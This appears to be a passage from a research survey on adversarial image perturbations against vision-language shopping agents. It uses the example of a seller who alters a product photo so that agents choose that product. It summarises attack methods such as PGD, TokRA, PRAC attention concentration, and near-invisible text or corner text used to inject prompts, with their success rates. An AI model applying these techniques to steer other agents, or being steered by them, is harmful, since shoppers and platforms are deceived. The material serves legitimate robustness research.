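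The number of altered images also matters. Wu and colleagues allow one per page. If one seller owned three of the five listings and altered all three images, the altered share of the area would triple to about 15%, while ε would stay the same.

The effect is much larger with video, because the ℓ2 size also grows with the number of frames. Zhang and colleagues group sampled frames into pairs and optimise a separate perturbation for each pair. For a clip with twenty sampled frames, a perturbation at 1/255 has an ℓ2 size √20 ≈ 4.5 times that of a single frame at 1/255. This is larger than the ℓ2 size of a perturbation at 4/255 on a still image of the same dimensions, even though the video perturbation is fainter in every frame.

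Computing time can also be part of the budget. The 2017 competition gave each program 500 seconds per 100 images. Aichberger and colleagues set no such limit and needed between 600 and about 74,000 optimisation steps per patch, depending on how many situations and models the patch had to work for. A long computation is a minor obstacle for a seller who prepares one photo in advance and uses it for months.

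### The dispute over norm bounds

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), a group from Google Brain and Princeton, argued that the field's standard rules had little to do with security. They found the same set-up in well over fifty papers on defences, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and adds a perturbation within a norm bound. They then examined the scenarios used to motivate this set-up. In one, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The group could not find any product or service whose attackers needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original.

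They also objected to using norms as a stand-in for human vision. Shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any of the usual norms. If the seller's white shirt had black lettering, moving the photo one pixel to the left would change some values along the edges of the letters by up to 255 steps, which an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 forbids.

Their last objection was that a defence's success within a norm bound didn't carry over to other attacks. They tested the digit classifier from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which no one had yet broken within its bound of 0.3, by changing only the background pixels of the images, by any amount. The digits remained legible, but the defence failed completely. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

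The shopping case answers part of this criticism because it has a plausible attacker who stands to gain money and has a reason to be discreet, since shoppers and staff can see the photo. Wu and colleagues argue that a faint perturbation is harder to detect than text and easier to deny. But Gilmer and colleagues had already considered deniability and treat it as an advantage to the attacker rather than a constraint. If the faint version fails, the attacker can try a stronger one.

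Another problem with ε in this setting is that shop visitors don't have the original photo to compare. The seller can photograph the shirt in different light, put a patterned cloth behind it, or take a hundred pictures and keep the one that is easiest to perturb. None of this counts towards ε. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers whose image must be indistinguishable from a given original from those who may submit anything that carries the required content or doesn't arouse suspicion. The seller is in the second group, because the picture only has to look like an ordinary photo of the shirt. So even if a study found that no perturbation within 8/255 worked on some agent, a seller might still be able to mislead that agent through the photo.

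Carlini and colleagues concede much of this in their 2019 reply and call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but they defend it because it is exact. Without stated limits on the attacker, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. With an ℓ∞ bound, anyone who has both versions of a picture can subtract one from the other, find the largest difference, and check that two studies held their attackers to the same limit. No comparable test exists for "looks like an ordinary product photo". Gilmer and colleagues grant that quantifiable rules made follow-up research easier. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the Gilmer and Carlini papers, as well as the 2014 paper with the panda. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the bound in that 2014 paper was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

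Carlini and colleagues add a stronger argument, that a model which fails within a norm bound will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues defend resistance to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and hold that no one can formally define the alternative, similarity of meaning. For agents, this reasoning holds only if the realistic attacker can do everything the bounded one can. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a norm bound makes the attacker both too weak, because real attackers need not stay within ε, and too strong, because they rarely control the model's entire input. An attack that perturbs a whole screenshot at 8/255 is therefore poor evidence of what a seller who controls one photo could do. Adding the region *R* to the definition removes most of this excess power, but the attacker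 can still set screenshot pixels exactly, whereas a seller can only upload a file, which the browser then scales.

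## What "imperceptible" means and how it is tested

A bound on ε limits what the seller may do to the photo, but the seller cares about what shoppers and the shop's staff see. Papers call a suitable photo "imperceptible", "stealthy" or "visually similar", and these words can stand for at least four claims. The strongest is that people can't tell the altered photo from the original even side by side. A weaker claim is that shoppers don't notice the change while browsing. A still weaker one is that they notice some grain on the shirt but blame a cheap camera or heavy compression. The weakest is that they plainly see something wrong with the picture but don't recognise it as an attack.

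Evidence for a stronger claim also supports the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The seller may need only the weakest claim to hold, since a shop is unlikely to remove a listing over a grainy photo.

### What the agent studies claim

Most studies of agents infer invisibility from the pixel budget, ε. Han and colleagues say only that their bound helps keep the image visually similar to the original, and they print sample screenshots for comparison. Wu and colleagues rely on convention. Seip and Hein do too, writing that at 8/255 people notice nothing or, at most, see a low-quality image.

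*MIRAGE* includes a test on people. Its attack redraws the attacker's region with an image generator and then adds a perturbation of up to 16/255 to the darkest 30% of the pixels, so ε covers only part of the change. Thirty participants each compared ten pairs of screenshots. One screenshot in each pair came from MIRAGE and the other from one of five rival attacks, and participants had to pick the one that appeared malicious. They picked MIRAGE's in 22 of 300 comparisons, or about 7%. The count ranged from 1 in 60 against one of the written-instruction attacks to 8 in 60 against a pop-up. (The paper's text gives 8 as the total for all trials, but its own table shows that this is the pop-up figure alone.)

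This test is easy to pass because four of the five competing attacks put readable text or a pop-up on the page, and the fifth covers the whole screen with noise. No pair included an unaltered screenshot. A participant who found both screenshots suspicious still had to choose one, and would presumably choose the pop-up. The study therefore shows that MIRAGE looks less malicious than these five attacks, but not how often a shopper would accept its picture as normal. The paper also acknowledges that the altered region can become noticeable on a simple, light-coloured background.

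### Tests on people

Better evidence comes from outside the agent literature. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people recruited online. Each participant judged 50 images, consisting of ten bird photographs in five versions: unaltered, and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, almost exactly the size of the seller's photo on the screen. Participants first saw examples of unaltered and perturbed pictures.

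*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested the visibility of M-Attack-V2, an attack meant to make closed VLMs describe a picture as something else. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and labelled each as clean or perturbed. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, always with the original on the left. They rated the difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2), or annoying (3).

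| Test | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs: perturbed images spotted | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| M-Attack-V2: perturbed images spotted | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| M-Attack-V2: clean images wrongly called perturbed | not tested | 6.9% | 2% |
| Pose photographs: mean rating, side by side | below 2 | below 2 | above 2.5 |

At 8/255, people spotted over 80% of the perturbed images in one test and about 27% in another. Differences in study design probably explain some of the gap. In the bird survey, participants saw the same photograph five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four out of five images were also perturbed, which would raise the score of anyone who habitually answered "perturbed". But participants did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, so they can't have answered that way throughout.

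Perturbations with the same ε also differ in visibility. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because all 40 pictures were perturbed and everyone had to pick 20, these figures necessarily average 50%. They rank the four attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would spot any of them. The ranking doesn't follow the ℓ2 norm either. SSA-CWA's perturbations had a slightly larger ℓ2 norm than AnyAttack's, but participants picked far fewer of them.

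These results show that the strongest claim is not generally true at 8/255, and even less so at 16/255. They fit the weaker claims better. People who were looking for perturbations missed them in more than half of the M-Attack-V2 pictures at 16/255, and shoppers who hadn't been warned would probably notice fewer.

The answers offered to participants can also change the result considerably. *IAP* (2025) describes a small visible-range patch optimised to blend into its surroundings. Twenty-eight people with a machine-learning background compared patched and clean images side by side and correctly identified the patched one in only 4.2% of cases, against 94.5% for an ordinary patch. But they could also answer that both images looked clean. People with a faint suspicion could choose that answer, so the 4.2% partly reflects how willing they were to say an image was patched.

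*AUV-Fusion* (2025), which studies attacks on shopping recommendations, required its 100 volunteers to choose which image in each of 50 pairs from shopping sites was the original. A score of 50% would mean they were guessing. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, to match how long shoppers typically look at a product. This design would work well for testing the seller's photo.

To test whether people see a perturbation as poor quality, researchers need ratings of single images. Some of these images must be unaltered, because ordinary photos have flaws too. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds on the same 27-inch monitor and scored its artefacts from 1 to 5. A quarter of the images were originals. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, also mixes real and altered images, and it excludes participants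 who fail at least two of six attention checks.

The claim about ordinary browsing is the hardest to test this way, because all these participants were looking for alterations or flaws. A direct test would be to give people some shopping to do and ask them afterwards whether anything on the page had looked odd.

### Similarity scores, and where ε misjudges visibility

Human tests take time, so many papers report a similarity score computed from the two images. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares them in small windows. For a window *x* in the original and the same window *y* in the altered image,

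$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is the variance of that brightness within the window, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. An image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

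Perturbations with the same ε can have very different SSIM scores. If half the pixels in a flat grey window move up by 8 steps and half move down by 8, in a random speckle, the average stays the same, the variance rises from 0 to 64, and the score falls to 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. If the same speckle is added to a patterned fabric whose brightness already has a standard deviation of 40 steps, the score is about 0.98. If the whole flat window instead gets lighter by 8 steps, from 200 to 208, the score is above 0.99. Every pixel moves by 8 steps in all three cases, so the ℓ∞ norm is the same in each, and so is the ℓ2 norm. People also find noise easier to see on a plain surface than on a busy one.

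The visibility of a perturbation can depend on the image as well as on the perturbation's size. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) notes that the noise is arguably less perceptible in a crowded shot of a marching band than in a shot of someone dancing, even though the band shot got the stronger perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), perturbations at 16/255 removed the kerbs beside a bobsled and drew faint images on the white background. The paper takes this as a sign that 16/255 is too large to leave human perception unaffected. Those perturbations targeted a network trained to resist attack, and attacking such a network tends to require more visible changes, as *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also observes.

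LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. It runs both images through an image classifier and measures how much the classifier's internal values differ at several layers. The weights on these differences come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0. Adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb networks of this kind, so a high score may partly reflect the network's sensitivity rather than a person's.

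*RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports both scores for its perturbed images. Average SSIM was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at the same budgets. The paper does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because low measured distortion doesn't show that people can't see the change.

Scores for a whole screenshot can also understate how noticeable a local change is. In the *MIRAGE* comparison, a pop-up got an LPIPS of 0.093, not far from MIRAGE's own 0.068, while the full-screen noise got 0.275. Yet participants picked out the pop-up in 52 of 60 comparisons, almost as often as the noise, which they picked out in 55. A pop-up leaves most of the page unchanged, so averaging over the page lowers its score.

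As usually computed, ε and these scores don't account for how large the picture appears to the viewer. Fine speckle that blends into the shirt on a phone at arm's length may be obvious on a large monitor, or when a shopper zooms in to check the fabric. If clicking the picture opens the seller's full-size file, the shopper also sees detail that tests on the small version in the product grid would not have covered.

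### Text at 2% opacity

Black text at 2% opacity on a white page changes the pixels under the letters from 255 to 250. That 5-step change is well within a bound of 8/255, and at 3% opacity the change is 8 steps, which is still within it. A model that can pick up the contrast can read the text.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this on phones in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026). In their attack, an app on the user's Android device draws a nearly transparent layer over the whole screen, and the agent's screenshots include it. They displayed a harmless phrase at opacities from 2% to 20% and checked whether each of six models could extract it, with 20 trials per setting. At 2%, the models extracted the phrase in 117 of 120 trials. Qwen3-VL-Plus failed once and AutoGLM-Phone twice, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V succeeded every time.

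The trials measured reading, and a model may read an instruction without following it. As part of a longer demonstration, Zhang, Xie and colleagues used a hidden notice to make an agent delay its next screenshot, but this single example gives no success rate.

They also didn't test whether people could see the text. They cite earlier work for a threshold of about 5% opacity, below which people usually don't notice text under normal viewing conditions. On a typical display, though, a grey of 250 is about 4% dimmer than white, so someone looking closely in good light might well make out large letters. For saved screenshots tampered with at 20% opacity, they claim only that the text is inconspicuous during brief inspection, and they concede that such overlays stay faintly visible up close.

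This text counts as a perturbation under the definition in the previous section, but in other respects it is closer to hidden writing. The attacker needs no gradients or search, and the attack relies on what the letters mean rather than on the weaknesses of a particular model. This helps explain why faint text worked on all six models, while optimised perturbations often fail on closed models. Boosting the screenshot's contrast makes the message readable, whereas boosting an optimised perturbation normally reveals only a meaningless pattern. Zhang, Xie and colleagues treat their method as a way to deliver an injected prompt.

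It therefore seems best to reserve "adversarial perturbation" for changes that depend on how a model processes pixels, and to call faint text hidden writing even when it fits within ε. A study that reports success at 8/255 should specify which it used. Repeating Seip and Hein's printed-text test at 3% opacity would also be a useful control, because it would show how much more an optimised perturbation achieves than faint text within the same bound.

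Two other tricks in the same study make ε an even weaker guide to what a user can see. One uses the rounded corners of phone screens. Screenshots are rectangular, so they include corner pixels that the display never shows. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip is nearly 80 pixels wide 12 pixels from the top. An attacker can write black text on white there, a change of 255 steps, without the user seeing it. All five agents tested read text placed in such corners.

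The other trick relies on the eye being less sensitive to colour than to brightness. Zhang, Xie and colleagues altered only the colour information to hide an app's icon in a picture that looks uniformly white to people, and models still identified the icon. They suggest that an attacker could send such a picture through a messaging app without any software on the victim's phone. That would bring the attack closer to the seller's position, but according to the security news site The Hacker News, they regard this scenario as an extension and not a measured result.

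### Effects on people who see only noise

All four senses of "imperceptible" concern what people notice or recognise. A perturbation could still influence someone who dismisses it as noise. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that perturbations made to fool image classifiers also affected how people classified pictures they saw only briefly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first showed 38 people brief glimpses of pictures perturbed by up to 32/255. Participants chose the wrong class 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down, which keeps its size but largely destroys its effect on networks. However, that bound is large, and part of the effect may have come from the perturbation covering up useful detail.

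Three further experiments, with nearly 400 people in each, used ε from 2/255 to 16/255 and had no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, and the perturbations pushed networks towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. Participants agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the bias grew with ε. In another experiment, the control was a mirror-image perturbation and the bias was the same size, so the presence of noise alone doesn't explain the result.

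Psychologists had already argued about how far people and networks agree on adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The dispute mostly concerned conspicuous images, such as synthetic patterns, so it doesn't settle what happens with faint perturbations. But it shows how much such results depend on the experimental design, and participants in the later experiments also had to choose between two answers.

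Faint perturbations can therefore affect people, but the measured effect is a few percentage points, in a task designed so that the original picture gave no help in choosing. The participants weren't shopping, and the perturbations targeted classifiers rather than agents. In the seller's case, shoppers can see that the photo shows a white T-shirt, and these experiments give little reason to think the perturbation would make them noticeably more likely to buy it.

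## Why faint changes in a small area can steer the model

The seller may change each colour value in the photo by only a few steps out of 255, and the photo fills about a twentieth of the page. There is a four-part explanation of how such small changes can still decide what the agent buys. Many tiny changes add up if they all push the model's output the same way. The seller can use gradients to work out which way each change should go. A small part of the page can have a large influence because a language model does not draw equally on all parts of its input. The agent has to choose one product, so a moderate shift in the model's scores can change which one it picks. There are objections to each part of this explanation, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

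### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, *w*·*x*. A perturbation δ changes that score by *w*·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

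Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If there are *n* values whose weights have an average magnitude of *m*, the shift is ε*mn*, which grows with the number of values even though the limit on each change stays the same.

Suppose a score is the weighted sum of four values, with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. Raising all four values by one step raises the score by only 2, because the negative weights cancel most of the gain. Raising the first and third and lowering the other two raises it by 8.

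The difference grows with the number of colour values. The seller's photo has 153,228 of them. Suppose each has a weight of magnitude 0.001 on a 0–1 scale, and ε is 8/255. Changes that match the signs of the weights shift the score by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 153,228 ≈ 4.8. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so their typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.001 × √153,228 ≈ 0.012, which is 391 times smaller. If the score were the log-odds of choosing the shirt (the logarithm of the chance that the agent picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't), the matched changes would raise a 20% chance to about 97%, while the random ones would typically move it by about 0.2 percentage points. The weights here are invented, but the ratio between the two shifts is √*n* for *n* colour values, whatever the size of the weights, which explains why random noise does so little damage.

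Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with ε at 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave in much the same way because designers build them from nearly linear components to make them easy to train, and they cited the success of their single-step attack as evidence.

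### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score of the unaltered picture also grows with the number of values. The shift may therefore stay the same relative to the score it has to overturn. To test this, they enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of values by more than 50. The perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits were just as visible at the larger size. The reported ℓ2 sizes correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 of the colour range per pixel at both sizes.

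They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black through grey to white, which a person would also see.

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that real pictures make up a thin slice of all possible combinations of pixel values. A classifier's boundary can separate two classes well within that slice but tilt so far that it lies close to the slice, so a small step out of the slice crosses the boundary. The boundary tilts like this when the classifier gives weight to directions in which the training pictures hardly vary, which reduces its accuracy little or not at all. In their experiments, preventing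 the classifier from fitting its training data too closely eliminated the strongest adversarial examples.

This criticism suggests that a large number of pixels does not create the weakness by itself, so a seller's photo would not necessarily become easier to perturb just because it has a higher resolution. Coordinated pixel changes still affect the model far more than random ones of equal size.

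A deep network seems to behave like a single linear score over small steps, but an attacker who wants to use a whole budget of 8/255 has to keep recomputing the gradient direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that successful perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image as they grew, and that some pointed slightly against it.

### Patterns that models use and people don't

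A rival account holds that the perturbations carry real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

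$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \quad \text{(useful)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 \quad \text{(robustly useful)}$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small changes to the image can make the feature misleading. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they will use such a feature as readily as a tail or a pair of ears. An attacker can then reverse the feature with changes that people don't notice.

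In their main experiment, they perturbed each training picture until an existing network assigned it some other class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with nothing visible to justify it. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

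A harder version of the experiment replaced each class with another by a fixed rule, so the visible content of the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, well above the 10% expected by chance. It must have learned something about the real classes, such as cats, from patterns that people can't see.

This theory also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled pictures. The kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

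Critics dispute how much the theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a model should learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may contribute, and cite adversarial examples built to avoid fragile features.

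In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two types are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation computed on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If those outputs barely change, the perturbation exploits a blind spot of one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful perturbations at a pixel budget of 1/255 moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real pictures of the two classes, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

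Bugs, the perturbations designed to fool only one network, also tended to stop working when the picture was altered. When Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures containing them, the network went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases. With ordinary perturbations, it kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

If the same holds for VLMs, a seller with a budget of 8/255 would mostly be using patterns that related models share. But the classifiers tested were small and worked on tiny pictures, and the point where one type gives way to the other may be quite different in a model with billions of parameters.

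### How gradients find the direction

A deep network has no fixed list of weights for the attacker to match, but its gradient serves the same purpose near any given picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses it repeatedly. If *x*ₖ is the picture after *k* steps, *x*₀ the original, *L* the loss for the attacker's target *t*, and α the step size, then

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, t))\big)$$

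The search starts from the original photo or a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker's software runs the model on the current picture, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient. It then changes each value by α in the direction that reduces the loss.

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the picture back within the budget. With an ℓ∞ bound, projection clips each value to its allowed range. If a value started at 200 and ε = 8/255, it must stay between 192 and 208, so a step that would take it to 208.5 leaves it at 208. Pixels outside the seller's photo return to their original values. The next step uses a new gradient, so a value that has been rising may begin to fall.

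One backward pass gives the direction in which to change each of the 153,228 colour values. An attacker who could only query the model would have to change one value, or one group of values, at a time and watch the output.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions, which is a risk because a deep network's loss is an irregular function of the picture. It started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the runs ended with very similar losses. The perturbations they found lay far apart, nearly at right angles to one another, so many different perturbations apparently work about equally well and a search needs little luck to find one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which applies such attacks to VLMs, describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its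 kind and much more effective than a single-step attack.

PGD has two limitations. It needs white-box access, and photos that Seip and Hein perturbed using open models had almost no effect on two closed ones. It also minimises only the loss it is given, and a low loss may not produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

### Replacing a picture token by token

Zhang and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of loss. Their attack, published in September 2026, is called TokRA, for token-level representation alignment. Suppose the attacker has a photo of a dog and wants Qwen3-VL to treat it as a particular photo of a cat. An attack on the output text would search for a perturbation that makes the model answer "cat". TokRA ignores the output and works on the visual tokens. It resizes the cat photo to match the dog photo, so that both produce the same number of tokens, and then makes each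 token of the dog photo resemble the token at the same position in the cat photo:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{\,i}(x + \delta),\; f_s^{\,i}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The inner sum runs over the *N* token positions, and the outer sum runs over the four routes by which Qwen3-VL passes an image to its language model (the main sequence and the three DeepStack additions). TokRA writes each change as ε·tanh(*u*) instead of clipping the perturbation. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, *u* can take any value during the search without the change exceeding the budget.

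Zhang and colleagues tried this on 469 pairs of photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the target when asked for the main object, said yes when asked whether the target was in the picture, and said no when asked whether the original subject was. They asked each question separately, and another language model judged the answers. TokRA met all three conditions in 8.7% of pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255, 64.4% at 8/255 and 72% at 16/255. The attack on the output text levelled off near 24% from 4/255 upwards.

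Zhang and colleagues explain the plateau by what each loss optimizes. Optimizing for the answer "cat" does nothing to remove the dog, and this attack did badly when they asked whether a dog was present. When TokRA moves a token towards the cat photo, it necessarily moves it away from the dog photo. Early stopping may be a simpler explanation for part of the plateau. They stopped the output-text attack as soon as the model's predicted answer matched the target, because longer runs made the model's language worse, so the attack may never use the extra pixel changes that a larger budget allows.

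Many attacks that failed the strict criterion still partly succeeded. In 80.6% of pairs at 4/255, the model confirmed that the target was present, which is about twice the strict success rate. It often merged the two photos into one scene, and in one example it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photo.

At 4/255, aligning only the main sequence of tokens succeeded in 12.6% of pairs, while aligning only the three DeepStack additions succeeded in 50.1%, more than the full attack. These extra routes into the early layers seem to be the easier targets. But the weakness doesn't depend on them, because TokRA still succeeded in 33.0% of pairs on Qwen2.5-VL, which has no DeepStack.

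On video, TokRA completely replaced the subject in 35.9% of 128 pairs at a budget of 1/255, but it almost never succeeded on still images at that budget. It isn't clear why. Varying the number of sampled frames made little difference. The clips came from a different collection than the photographs, which could explain some of the gap.

TokRA is strong evidence that a coordinated change of a few steps in pixel value can overwrite what a VLM reports about a picture, but much weaker evidence about the shopping page. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the whole image (an area share of 100%), while the seller controls all the pixels behind only about 36 of the page's 1,000 tokens, and the other listings' tokens stay unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also did not require the perturbation to work on other models or survive compression. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5, their search did not converge within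 the 500 iterations they allowed.

### Why influence need not follow area

One might object that those other tokens dilute the photo's influence. If every token contributed equally to the output, a photo that supplied 5% of the tokens would have 5% of the influence, and adding text and earlier screenshots would reduce that share further.

But a transformer does not weigh tokens equally. Each time the language model produces a word, its attention heads decide how much to draw on each earlier token. A head computes a matching score *s* for every token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

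$$\alpha_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

Suppose the page has 1,000 visual tokens, 50 of them from the seller's photo. With equal scores, the photo gets 5% of the weight. If a perturbation raises the scores of those 50 tokens by 1, the photo's share rises to 12.5%. An increase of 2 raises it to 28%, and an increase of 3 to 51%. Because weight grows exponentially with score, a small further increase can offset the effect of adding more content to the page. If the rest of the page doubled to 1,900 tokens, the seller would need to raise the scores by only another 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to keep the same share.

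This shows that a small area could attract a large share of the attention, but not that a faint perturbation can bring it about. Seip and Hein set out to do exactly that in April 2026 with an attack they call PRAC, short for preference redirection via attention concentration. Its objective leaves the model's answer open and raises the photo's share of the attention on the screenshot:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|T|\,|S|}\sum_{t \in T}\;\sum_{(h,l) \in S}\log\frac{\Psi^{h,l}(t, P)}{\Psi^{h,l}(t, V)}$$

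Ψ is the total attention that output token *t* gives to a set of visual tokens in head *h* of layer *l*. *P* contains the tokens that overlap the seller's photo, and *V* contains all tokens of the screenshot. *T* and *S* restrict the sum to the output tokens and heads that rely most on the image. Because of the logarithm, the attack does better by gaining some attention in many heads than by gaining a lot in a few.

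The output tokens come from a text in which the model justifies choosing the seller's product. Seip and Hein produced this text by letting the model recommend a product freely, inserting the seller's product name, and having the model complete the rest.

### Averaging over positions and competitors

Seip and Hein computed the gradient for every position at each step and moved the pixels in the average direction, so that one photo would work in all five positions. When they removed this averaging from a comparable attack on the output text, its success rate fell by about 80%.

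They rotated the competing products by changing one of the four other listings every 50 steps. At the end, they took candidate photos from the later part of the search and kept the one that won most often against products it had not been compared with before.

The pace of the rotation seems to matter. Chameleon, an earlier attack, combines an attention objective with one on the output text. Seip and Hein's version of it changed the position and all four competitors at every step. Agents chose the product in only 31.1% of trials, which Seip and Hein attribute to the gradient being inconsistent from one step to the next.

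PRAC allowed changes of 8/255 to one of five product photos, although rounding took some saved images to 9/255. The photo measured 157 × 220 pixels on a 960 × 540 page, or 6.7% of the area, slightly more than in the running example. This set-up produced the 83.7% average mentioned earlier, compared with 20.7% for clean photos. The attack on the output text, which trained the photo to make the model write the justification, reached 61.1% with the same averaging and rotation. On the booking site with eight listings, the picture covered 4.9% of the page, and PRAC averaged 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for clean pictures. The table gives the rates by model, with the shop figures averaged over five system prompts.

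| Model | Shop, clean | Shop, output text | Shop, PRAC | Booking, clean | Booking, output text | Booking, PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.3% | 51.1% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 42.1% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.9% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 9.8% | 17.3% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 81.2% | 97.7% | 13.9% | 42.1% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA | 20.8% | 54.5% | 69.1% | 12.4% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The results behind the booking site's average varied widely by model. PRAC worked as well on Qwen3-VL there as in the shop, but it succeeded in only about a quarter of the trials on GLM-4.6V. The booking site has a smaller picture than the shop, more positions, and ratings and prices next to each listing, so the drop can't be attributed to dilution alone.

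The EvoCUA figures are also less certain than the others. With two of the five prompts, 30% to 38% of runs produced no valid choice, and Seip and Hein excluded these runs. If the attack had failed in every excluded run, PRAC's advantage over clean photos with those prompts would almost disappear.

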